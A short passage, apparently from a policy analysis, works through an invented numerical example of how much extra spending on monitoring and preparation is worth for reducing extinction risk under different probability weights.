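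The invented example gives a rough limit on what such measures are worth for reducing extinction risk alone. Adapt includes 3 units more spending on monitoring and preparation than Safeguards. With a 5% weight on the high-risk world and *q* at 50%, this extra spending is worth up to 11.25 units. With a 1% weight, it is worth at most 2.25 units, so other benefits, such as fewer thefts and shorter outages, would have to be worth at least 0.75 units to justify it.
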